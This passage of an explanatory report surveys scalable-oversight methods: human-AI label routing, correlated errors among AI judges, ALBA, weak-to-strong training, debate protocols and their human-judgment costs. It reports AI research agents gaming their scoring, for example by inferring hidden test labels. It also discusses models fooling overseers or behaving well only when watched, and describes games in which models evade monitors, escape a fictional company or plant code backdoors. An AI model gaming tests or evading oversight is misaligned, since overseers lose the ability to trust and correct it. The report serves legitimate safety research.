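| *RLTHF*, chatbot conversations | 6%, using existing labels | 74.7% | 89.6% |
| *RLTHF*, summaries | 7%, using existing labels | 78.8% | 88.0% |
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | 15% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu, Dahmani and colleagues | 1–7% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 30–40% in one comparison | 65.3% with Sonnet | 0.3 points below the better source, on average |

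Routing seems to work when the AI model's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes and people do better than the model on cases that are hard for it. Fact-checking single sentences met both conditions, but detecting deception met only the second, and only on some tasks. Some of the researchers who ran these studies have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial $11 million grant to combine people and AI into better judges.

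Developers can also limit how many wrong labels they accept. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends easy cases to a fast language model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the hardest to human experts. It sets the cutoffs so that, with high probability, the overall error rate stays below a chosen limit. In the paper's tests, this reduced the cost of labeling by 79%. But because the limit applies only to the overall rate, the errors could all fall on one rare subject, such as wheelchair access.

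### Letting people see the AI model's answer

Routing leaves people with the hardest cases, so help from an AI model would be useful there. In the Google DeepMind study, it helped raters most to see the search results and quotations the AI rater had found, without its reasoning or conclusion. When people used this evidence to check the 280 low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

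Showing people the AI rater's reasoning and conclusion along with the evidence made them more accurate when the rater was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Evidence alone helped at first, but after more practice people did just as well without it. By then, seeing the AI rater's conclusions and confidence made their judgments worse.

Shi and colleagues found a similar problem. On the questions Sonnet had got wrong, people who saw three possible answers from it were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people working without help. The researchers caution that differences between the groups could explain part of this gap.

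This is a serious concern for iterated amplification, because H always works from X's answers. A wrong cost estimate from X could persuade H to accept a design that H would otherwise have questioned. It might help if X showed H its sources before its conclusion, or if H wrote down a rough answer first, but either would take more of H's time. In the Google DeepMind study, people made about 25 ratings an hour without help and about 15 with the evidence.

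Letting an AI model split the question also risks leaving out the subtask that matters. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break difficult items into subtasks and send people the ones it had low confidence in. This helped with reading long documents and finding facts, but not with detecting deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model might produce subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive, so people could answer every subtask correctly and still miss the deception.

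### Mistakes that more AI judges won't catch

AI judges are cheap enough that a developer could ask ten of them instead of one. This helps less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

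n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For ten judges, this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. More judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

Better models won't necessarily fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model designed for making decisions, so passing cases from one type of judge to the other gained little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that checks based on agreement find no contradiction when models share a consistent error.

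In Shi and colleagues' data, human errors were less correlated with AI errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). A human label can therefore be worth buying even when people are less accurate overall, because people are less likely to share an AI's mistakes.

Human labels can also improve the AI labels. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues had AI models filter a set of preference pairs, which raised their reward model's average test score by only 0.1 points. Showing the AI models similar pairs that people had already labeled increased that gain by 0.9 points. Filtering by people raised the score by 2.3 points.

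The people in that project did more than give a quick opinion. In a separate test, people improved the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidelines, search engines and AI assistants. Cheap human labels may therefore provide little of the benefit that makes human labels worth paying for.

An AI judge also can't supply facts it has no way to find. It can look up the length of a bus route, but if nobody has recorded how often drivers skip a stop, it can't look that up, though someone who rides that bus might know.

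Human judgments about values are harder to replace, because whether a label is correct depends partly on what people want. *Human-AI Complementarity* argues that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, and that those preferences keep changing. A good enough AI model might be able to predict what a committee of riders would say about longer waits in exchange for lower fares, without the committee having to meet. But developers would still need some of the committee's real answers to check the predictions.

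Written criteria can reduce the number of human decisions needed. H could decide once that an assessment must cover wheelchair access, and an AI judge could apply that rule to ten million assessments for about $100,000, at a cent each. The rule doesn't specify how much extra cost better access would justify, so H would still have to decide some of those trade-offs or write more rules.

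## Weaker AI overseers inside the amplification loop

Developers could also use the system from one round of training as the overseer for the next. Christiano proposed this in ALBA, an early version of iterated amplification. People directly oversee only the first and weakest system, A₁. A team of A₁ copies then oversees the training of A₂, a team of A₂ copies oversees A₃, and so on. Each team also learns to recognize questions it can't judge reliably and sends those to a person.

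Suppose people train A₁ to judge small transit questions, such as whether a bus route stops near a hospital. When A₂ assesses a whole route, copies of A₁ can each check one part of the assessment and combine their verdicts. If A₂ recommends that wheelchair users have a longer trip to the stop in exchange for lower fares, and the copies have seen nothing similar, they ask H whether the trade is acceptable.

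Christiano wrote code, *alba*, to make each step precise, but ran it only with stand-ins for the AI systems. The accompanying notes describe the scheme as theoretical, with several "deal-breaking problems" still to solve.

### How the number of human queries could fall

The table shows an optimistic case in which each round needs 25,000 evaluations. As in earlier examples, H takes four minutes and costs $4 per evaluation. An overseeing team makes ten calls to the previous system at half a cent each, so it costs 5 cents per evaluation.

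| Round | Share of evaluations sent to H | Human evaluations | Cost of H's time | Cost of running the AI team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25,000 | $100,000 | None |
| 2 | 10% | 2,500 | $10,000 | $1,250 |
| 3 | 1% | 250 | $1,000 | $1,250 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 25 | $100 | $1,250 |

H does 27,775 evaluations over the four rounds, compared with 100,000 if H oversaw every round directly. But the shares in the table are made up, and the real ones might not fall so fast. Later overseers have more of H's answers to learn from, but they have to judge harder work, some of it unlike anything H has seen.

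The questions that still reach H would probably also take longer to answer. If each of the 250 questions in round 3 took an hour, H would spend 250 hours on them, compared with 167 hours for the 2,500 questions in round 2 at four minutes each.

The AI team's cost limits how much developers save by asking H less. Going from round 3 to round 4 saves $900 of H's time, but the team still costs $1,250. The team also can't check every attempt. If an attempt by the new system costs one cent and an evaluation costs five, the team can judge one attempt in five under the break-even rule. If each evaluation takes a hundred calls instead of ten, the team can judge only one in fifty. The new system would therefore still have to learn from evaluations of a sample of its attempts, even if H never answered another question.

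### Whether the chain keeps H's intent

The argument for ALBA works by induction. A₁ tries to do what H wants, because H trained it and is capable enough to notice its mistakes. A team of A₁ copies also tries to do what H wants, because every member does. The team is more capable than A₂, so it can judge A₂'s work and train A₂ to do what H wants. The same reasoning applies to A₃ and every system after it.

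People have challenged each step. An assistant may already need to be very capable to help train better ones, so H might face the most dangerous part of the problem in the first round. One possible reply is that A₁ only has to be useful in a team. It can be worse than H at everything, as long as ten copies do slightly better than one.

A team of well-meaning copies of A₁ can also do something none of them intended. For example, each copy might approve its own part of a transit plan even though the parts conflict. The reply is that amplification only combines answers and doesn't train anything, so nothing in it rewards the team for working against H. The team's failures should therefore look like ordinary mistakes, though these can still spread from one level to the next.

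Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubted that it makes sense to say a system stays aligned while its abilities grow. In a post also titled *ALBA*, he considered a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people can think of. A more capable system can create circumstances nobody thought of, where the reward no longer matches happiness. For example, bus riders' satisfaction might be a fine goal for a system that only sets timetables, but not for one that can also influence what riders read about buses. Armstrong thought ALBA was good in practice but had conceptual problems.

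One way to answer Armstrong is to call a system aligned if it is doing its best to give H what H wants, so that any failures come from a lack of ability. Christiano agreed that questioning his definitions was reasonable and that his whole approach might break down there.

The last step assumes that a more capable overseer is hard to fool. But training tries many variations and reinforces whatever scores well, so it can find answers that exploit a flaw in the overseer even if A₂ never tries to deceive anyone. A₂ could also learn to behave well only when it expects to be evaluated. The overseer would be harder to fool if it could see some of A₂'s reasoning as well as its answers.

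Starting from pretrained language models makes this step harder. If A₂ is a large model already pretrained on much of the internet, it may be more capable than a team of A₁ copies before the team starts training it.

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* makes the broader criticism that Christiano's answer to one objection tends to make another problem worse, and it finds no concrete design in which every part works at once. Such a conflict could arise in the first two steps, because a weaker A₁ is safer to train, but if it is too weak, a team of copies may be no better than a single copy.

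*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also raises a mathematical objection to a tower in which each AI supervises the one below and can modify itself. No general procedure can determine, for every such supervisor, whether its verdicts will stay the same after its next modification. Adding another supervisor doesn't help, because the same problem applies to the new one. This rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that any particular tower will fail. Similar results apply to ordinary software, which people still test and use.

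### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In ALBA, the overseeing team is supposed to be more capable than the system it trains. Weak-to-strong training drops this requirement. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model trains directly on the labels, including any mistakes. Developers hope the strong model already understands the task, so the labels only have to show it which task to do.

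OpenAI researchers tested this in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained small models on correct answers, had them label new examples, and trained much larger models on those labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

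The best possible score is what the strong model gets after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the best possible score is 80%, the student has closed 15 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.75.

| Task | Typical result | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | PGR of about 0.5 for GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 | Rewarding the student for confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher |
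| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | PGR of about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the replies, without preference labels |

Rewarding confidence raised the PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the weakest teacher trained the strongest student. But the method did worst at predicting human preferences, the task most like predicting H's judgments.

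Students also learned their teachers' mistakes. On the preference task, students much larger than their teachers often improved at first, then got worse as they began copying the errors. With unlimited labels, a student could imitate its teacher perfectly and so perform no better than the teacher.

For chess, Burns and colleagues also put two models of intermediate size between the first teacher and the final student, with each model labeling puzzles for the next. This worked better than having the first teacher train the final student directly, but in early tests it helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on preferences. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also found that training worked better when the teacher and student were closer in size. A model with 7 billion parameters improved more with a teacher of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion.

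Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got much better results from a chain of models, in which each student becomes the next teacher, by discarding doubtful labels. They trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether its answer was correct, and passed only the most trusted labels to the next student. The first model in the chain had 0.6 billion parameters and solved 6.9% of chess puzzles, and the last had 14 billion parameters.

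| How the 14-billion-parameter model trained | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| On unfiltered labels from the smallest model | 38.1% |
| On unfiltered labels, through a chain | 39.1% |
| On trusted labels from the smallest model | 44.1% |
| On trusted labels, through a chain | 48.2% |
| On the same number of correct answers | 40.0% |

The chain did better than training on correct answers partly because of which puzzles the filter selected. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles from the smallest model but replaced its moves with the official answers, the score fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%.

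However, the filter has to learn from examples with correct answers. The researchers chose chess for the chain because its large puzzle collection had enough such examples for several generations. They also found that a filter trained on one format, such as multiple-choice questions, worked less well on another. A transit project would need H to label examples for its filter, probably for several kinds of question.

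### AI researchers working on the training method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, look for better weak-to-strong methods. They gave the agents a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. The agents had to use only the weak model's labels to train the strong model to predict which chatbot replies people preferred.

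Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, using 800 agent-hours at a total cost of about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated when the weak model was likely to be wrong. It based this estimate on the weak model's confidence, whether the strong model agreed, and how stable the strong model's preference was when the question was reworded. It then combined the two models' judgments into new labels, trained the strong model on those and repeated the process.

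The methods didn't always transfer. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, the method with a PGR of 0.78 improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance.

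The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. On mathematics, one agent skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer. On programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether their score went up. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found and recommended testing every method on data the agents had never been scored on.

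This work saved researchers' time more than labelers' time. People still had to choose the problem and provide the correct answers that defined the PGR. The same was true of a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in which AI agents reduced ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat proposals from experienced researchers, who had no chance to refine their ideas. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. But existing tests could measure all ten behaviors, and on tasks that are hard to check, people could misjudge the work and miss an agent's mistakes.

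### Giving a weak judge a critic

A less capable overseer may judge better if another AI points out possible mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debate version, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct.

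The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves every answer gets a low score even if most answers are correct.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Effect of the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the instructions |
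| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, could be chance |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, could be chance |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. Neither was true in the cases where it didn't help. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from the gpt-oss experiments, the judges did their own checking in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. When they had a critic, they tended to summarize its argument instead of testing it. This explanation is still tentative because it is based on only five pairs of models.

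Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, which matters in training because a model learns to repeat whatever its judge rewards. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement changed almost nothing. On programming, replacing the critic with a second proposer didn't give the same benefit, so the critic's objections mattered more than the extra computation.

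This is encouraging for a chain of overseers, since one critique adds little work. For a transit assessment, a critic might point out that the cost estimate leaves out new ramps, and the judge could check this. But Elasky and colleagues tested only the judges' verdicts and trained no model on them. They also needed correct answers to find out whether the critic was better than the judge, and H would have to provide some of these for the transit question.

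### Success rates for a whole chain

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of AI overseers would succeed if the systems being overseen tried to escape control. They had language models play four games between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent, called Houdini. They then gave each model Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for both roles. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the chance that the Guard wins is

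p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

In this formula, H is a rating, not the human overseer. The Guard has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when Houdini is rated 400 points higher.

In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer for the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more opportunities to fail.

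Suppose the final system's general ability is 400 points above the first overseer's, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Let a be the Guard's advantage over an equally capable Houdini, in points. With n equal steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

(1 + 10^((400/n − a)/400))^(−n).

| Guard's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
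|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

A chain of overseers helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight. When the two are equally hard, even an overseer as capable as its opponent loses half the time, so adding steps makes the chain more likely to fail.

The researchers fitted the actual relationship between general ability and skill for each game, then calculated the best number of steps. These are the results for a gap of 400 points:

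| Game | What Houdini tries to do | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convince a judge of its assigned answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid being identified as the killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful feature in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The debate result looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses in debate would be right half the time. As the gap widens, the success rate falls toward 50% for debate and generally keeps falling for the other games.

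The games differed in who benefited more from extra ability. In debate, stronger models were better judges but no more persuasive. With hidden code, ability helped the attacker more, mainly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, though those backdoors were no harder to detect.

These percentages show what could happen if ALBA's training failed and the overseers had to catch a hostile successor without human help. They aren't forecasts for ALBA, which tries to train each system not to work against its overseer, whereas the researchers told Houdini to work against the Guard. The Guards also had no person to ask, and several of them worked together only in Mafia. The researchers ran only single steps and multiplied the estimated results, although mistakes in a real chain could affect one another.

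### The human work that remains

People would still have to oversee the first system and answer the questions that later overseers send them. They would also have to check some of the verdicts that overseers gave with high confidence, because the overseers would not send those to people even when the verdicts were wrong.

These checks put a lower limit on H's work. Suppose H reviews 1,000 random verdicts in each of rounds 2 to 4 of the earlier example. In round 4, H would do 1,025 evaluations instead of 25. Over the four rounds, H's total would rise from 27,775 to 30,775, still less than a third of what direct oversight would take.

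The checks could matter a lot if the overseers are unreliable. In the two-step chain with a 400-point advantage, each step succeeds about 76% of the time. If people caught and corrected half the failures at each step, each would succeed about 88% of the time, and the chain's chance of success would rise from 58% to 77%. Catching half the failures would be difficult, though, because people would find the later systems' work the hardest to judge.

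Developers would also need test questions that no system in the chain had been trained or scored on, and people to inspect any new training methods that AI researchers proposed. Some of this work wouldn't shrink as the systems improved, since each new system might find new ways to cheat.

No published experiment seems to have measured how many human queries a chain of overseers saves over several rounds. The chess chains come closest, but their correct answers came from an existing puzzle collection, and neither study measured how much human effort it would have taken to get those answers from people. A direct test would train several generations with a person available to each overseer. It would record how often the overseers asked for help, how long people took to answer, and how many mistakes random checks found, then compare the final system with one that people had overseen in every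 round.

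## How few human judgments could suffice in theory

If two AI systems disagree about the answer to a large question, a person can settle it without looking at most of the work behind the answer. Suppose one AI, Alice, says that design A is the better transit system, and the other, Bob, disagrees. Alice lists the five subanswers she relied on. If her answer is wrong, either she combined the subanswers badly or at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to the mistake. If he points to a subanswer, Alice lists the five answers behind that one, and Bob points again. Even in a tree of 19,531 questions, they reach the bottom after six moves, and a person judges the one small question they still disagree about.

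This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides who is right. Theorists have since worked out how little the judge has to look at. Their results range from one judgment per answer to many thousands, depending on their assumptions about the debaters, the judge and the argument.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

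*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits the judge reads. The debate is over a yes-or-no question about an n-bit input. Both debaters know the input and take turns writing messages of any length. The judge reads some bits of the input and the messages, choosing each bit based on those already read, and then gives a verdict. The question's debate query complexity is the fewest bits the judge must read for the debater with the right answer to be able to win, whatever the opponent writes.

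For example, suppose a city prefers design A if it is cheaper and also either faster or more accessible. A circuit for this rule has two steps, called gates. The first combines "faster" and "more accessible" with OR, and the second combines the result with "cheaper" using AND. If design A is cheaper but neither faster nor more accessible, the OR gate outputs 0, so the AND gate does too.

In cross-examination, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. Suppose Alice falsely claims that the city prefers design A, so she has to write 1 for the AND gate. If she writes 0 for the OR gate, Bob points to the AND gate, because 1 AND 0 is 0. If she writes 1 for the OR gate, Bob points to the OR gate, because 0 OR 0 is 0. However large the circuit is, a false answer always forces Alice to write at least one value that doesn't follow from its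 inputs. If she writes every value correctly, Bob has no error to point to.

The judge reads the location Bob gives, which takes log₂(size) bits for a circuit with that many gates. The judge then reads Alice's value for that gate (one bit) and the gate's two inputs (two bits). The total is

log₂(size) + 3.

For a calculation with 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, this is 23 bits, with 20 to locate the step and three to check it. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit, so a trillion steps would take about 43.

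Without cross-examination, the debaters could start from the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow until they reach a bit of the original input. The judge reads every choice, so the amount of reading depends on the circuit's depth (the number of gates on its longest path). This works well for shallow circuits, but if a circuit with 2²⁰ gates is 1,024 gates deep, the judge may have to read 1,025 bits instead of 23.

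Twenty-three bits take much less human work than 23 decisions would. The first 20 identify which step to check, so the judge only has to decide whether that step is right.

### Why the judge can't read much less

If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge needs to read at least log₂ n bits. Each bit can send the judge to one of two places next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits has at most 2^ℓ − 1 possible places to look. If that is less than n, there is some input bit the judge would never read in any debate. Two inputs that differ only in that bit can have different correct answers, and the judge would have to rely on the debaters' claims about which input was the real one. A judge who chooses bits at random and may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

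Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that the questions a judge can settle by reading only a fixed multiple of log n bits are those in a class called PSPACE/poly. Roughly, these are the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of n and a limited set of hints that depend only on the input's length.

Earlier work had shown that debate could settle these problems if the judge did a reasonable amount of calculation at the end. In the new proof, the debaters do that calculation instead. Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. Any question that debate can settle with a judge who does the calculation can therefore also be settled with a judge who reads very little.

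The fixed multiple still matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, but that is the minimum, and the formula would give 63 if the judge's calculation took n³ steps. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, since a problem that needs little memory can still take an extremely long time to solve.

### When some steps need a person's opinion

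In these debates, the judge only applies known rules, such as 1 AND 0 = 0. Some steps in the transit question have no such rule, like deciding whether a ten-minute delay is acceptable. To study these steps, theorists treat human judgment as an oracle, which answers questions without showing how it works.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that cross-examination still works in this setting when the debaters have limited computing power. Alice writes out her whole argument, including what she predicts people would say at each step. Bob points to a step, and the judge checks it, asking a person if necessary. If people always answer the same question the same way, one human judgment is enough, however long the argument is.

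The debaters, Alice and Bob, predict human answers from what they learned in training, so only the judge's questions go to real people. They might predict a million human opinions while a person gives one. H' does something similar in amplification, but without an opponent looking for bad predictions.

People don't always agree, so the 2023 paper also covers judgments that vary. In one of its examples, an AI system reviews studies on caffeine and learning and must exclude those with clear methodological flaws. Alice might predict that 75% of people would call a study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people about that study and checks whether the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

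The number of people needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in human opinion. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number K. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than K points. An average of many opinions has a K of about 1. If a conclusion requires a thousand separate opinions to all be yes, K can be about 1,000.

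The number of human answers the judge then needs is proportional to K² and doesn't depend directly on the length of the argument. But the published protocol sets d to 150 × K, rounded up, and requires 192d² × ln 100 answers. Even with K = 1, settling one objection takes about 20 million answers, or 166 years of full-time work at one minute per answer.

The researchers wanted to prove that the number of human judgments stays fixed as arguments get longer, and didn't try to make it small. The protocol needs so many judgments because very small errors in Alice's predictions could add up over a long argument, so it has to catch them. With K = 1, it checks whether her prediction is within about a sixth of a percentage point. Checking a prediction of 75% to within ten points would take only about 75 people, but larger errors could then go undetected.

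### Mistakes that Bob can't find

In the 2023 protocol, Alice has to write out the full argument and Bob has to be able to check all of it. An argument with six levels and 99 subclaims for every claim has more than 900 billion claims at the bottom, too many to write out and check in practice. The debaters could instead expand only the branch they disagree about, as in the opening example, but Bob would then have to choose the right branch without seeing what lies below it.

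Sometimes Bob can't find the false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but no known method can quickly find its factors. Alice claims the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob knows at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. This is called an obfuscated argument, and it came up in earlier debate experiments as well as in theory.

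In their solution, Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the mistake. Alice earns points by showing that an estimate is too high or too low. If one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice can't find an estimate that is far off, so she earns almost nothing. A person judges only the last claim Alice and Bob reach.

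Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the guarantee covers his average result over many questions. An honest Alice can also lose unless her argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which broke the main theorem. Three other researchers found and fixed the error and joined as authors.

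### How many checks a fragile argument needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns the same condition into a simpler protocol with a guarantee for every individual question. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 comparable transit projects finished within budget, and names 66 that did. Her conclusion is false only if at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. So if her conclusion is false and Bob picks one of the 66 claims at random, he has at least a 26% chance of picking a false one.

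If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 projects finished within budget, a single false claim would overturn her conclusion. Bob's chance of picking that claim could be as low as 1 in 50.

In general, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is ρ, the argument's fractional block sensitivity. If Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one. In the first example, he gives each of the 66 claims a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. In the second, he gives each of the 50 claims a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

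Alice loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, she splits the subclaim Bob picked, and they continue down to the bottom level, where a person judges one claim. A debate with d levels catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so one debate usually isn't enough. About 3ρᵈ debates give a 95% chance of catching it, and about ρᵈ log n make catching it nearly certain.

| Argument at every level | ρ | Human judgments for a 95% chance, two levels | Human judgments for a 95% chance, six levels |
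|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 subclaims true, and a majority is enough | About 4 | About 50 | About 12,000 |
| Five subclaims, all of which must be true | 5 | About 75 | About 47,000 |
| 50 of 99 subclaims true, and a majority is enough | 50 | About 7,500 | About 47 billion |

At one minute each, 12,000 judgments take 200 hours, much less time than checking the 900 billion claims at the bottom of such a tree. But if each claim has five subclaims that must all be true, the tree has only 15,625 claims at the bottom, and it would be quicker to check them all. The method would therefore not help with a cost estimate that is wrong whenever any of its parts is wrong.

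Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions. Such a protocol needs at least 0.9ρᵈ answers to be right at least 95% of the time, if the questions at the bottom are all different. The 2023 protocol can still use a single judgment because the lower bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. If Bob can predict human answers well, he can search the whole argument himself and show a person only the mistake he finds. This takes very little human time, though the search may take far too much computing.

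### Spot checks without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether developers can count on having two equally capable debaters, one of them truthful. They propose protocols in which a single AI system has to convince the judge. They assume that the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share ε of the human answers behind it changed. The conclusion can then be wrong only if more than ε of those answers are wrong, so random checks are likely to find a wrong answer.

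If ε is 5%, for example, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer. The difficulty is stopping the AI system from changing its answers after it sees which ones the judge wants to check, so it has to commit to all of them first. In the most efficient version, which assumes the AI system can't break certain kinds of cryptography, the number of human answers needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

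When a conclusion depends on every answer being right, the judge may have to check all the answers, and earlier work had proved that no single-system protocol can avoid this in general. Chen and colleagues suggest making arguments sturdier by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. But a transit decision could depend on one opinion about how much risk of a breakdown is acceptable, and spot checks would probably miss a mistake in that opinion.

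| Protocol | Human answers needed | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023), consistent judgments | One | The debaters can write out and check the whole argument |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023), varying judgments | Proportional to K² | Small changes in opinion have a limited effect, K, on the conclusion |
| Li and colleagues | About ρᵈ log n | No split has a sensitivity above ρ |
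| Chen and colleagues | About 1/ε, in the most efficient version | The conclusion survives changes to a share ε of the answers |

### From checking an answer to training X

These numbers are for checking one disputed answer, and training X involves millions of answers. Spending one minute on each of ten million answers would take a person about 167,000 hours. This is a quarter of the time H would need to make four decisions per question, but it is still 83 years of full-time work.

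Developers could have people judge only a sample of the debates. At $60 an hour, a one-minute judgment costs $1. If a debate cost one cent to run, people could judge one in a hundred under the break-even rule, compared with one in 400 when H makes four decisions. A debate with a million written steps would probably cost much more than a cent. If it cost a dollar, judging every debate would cost no more than the computing, but ten million debates would cost $20 million for computing and judging together.

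These debate protocols also change people's job, because Alice chooses how to split a claim, whereas in amplification H chooses the subquestions. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify whether a split is valid, but they don't include these checks in their count. If Alice's split leaves out wheelchair access, for example, Bob could object, but a person would have to decide whether he was right. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, Bob may miss the omission too.

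### Judges who slip

Most of these proofs treat a person's answer as correct by definition, or assume that people are right on average. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for mistakes by the person doing the checking. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. In the worst case, every slip lets a false claim pass, so the chance that it passes one check is at most

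1 − c(1 − q).

A false claim passes n checks with probability at most pⁿ, where p is the highest probability that it passes a single check. If the AI system always gives adequate answers, a true claim passes all n checks with probability at least cⁿ, where c is the lowest probability that it passes a single check. More checks therefore make a false claim less likely to pass, but also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

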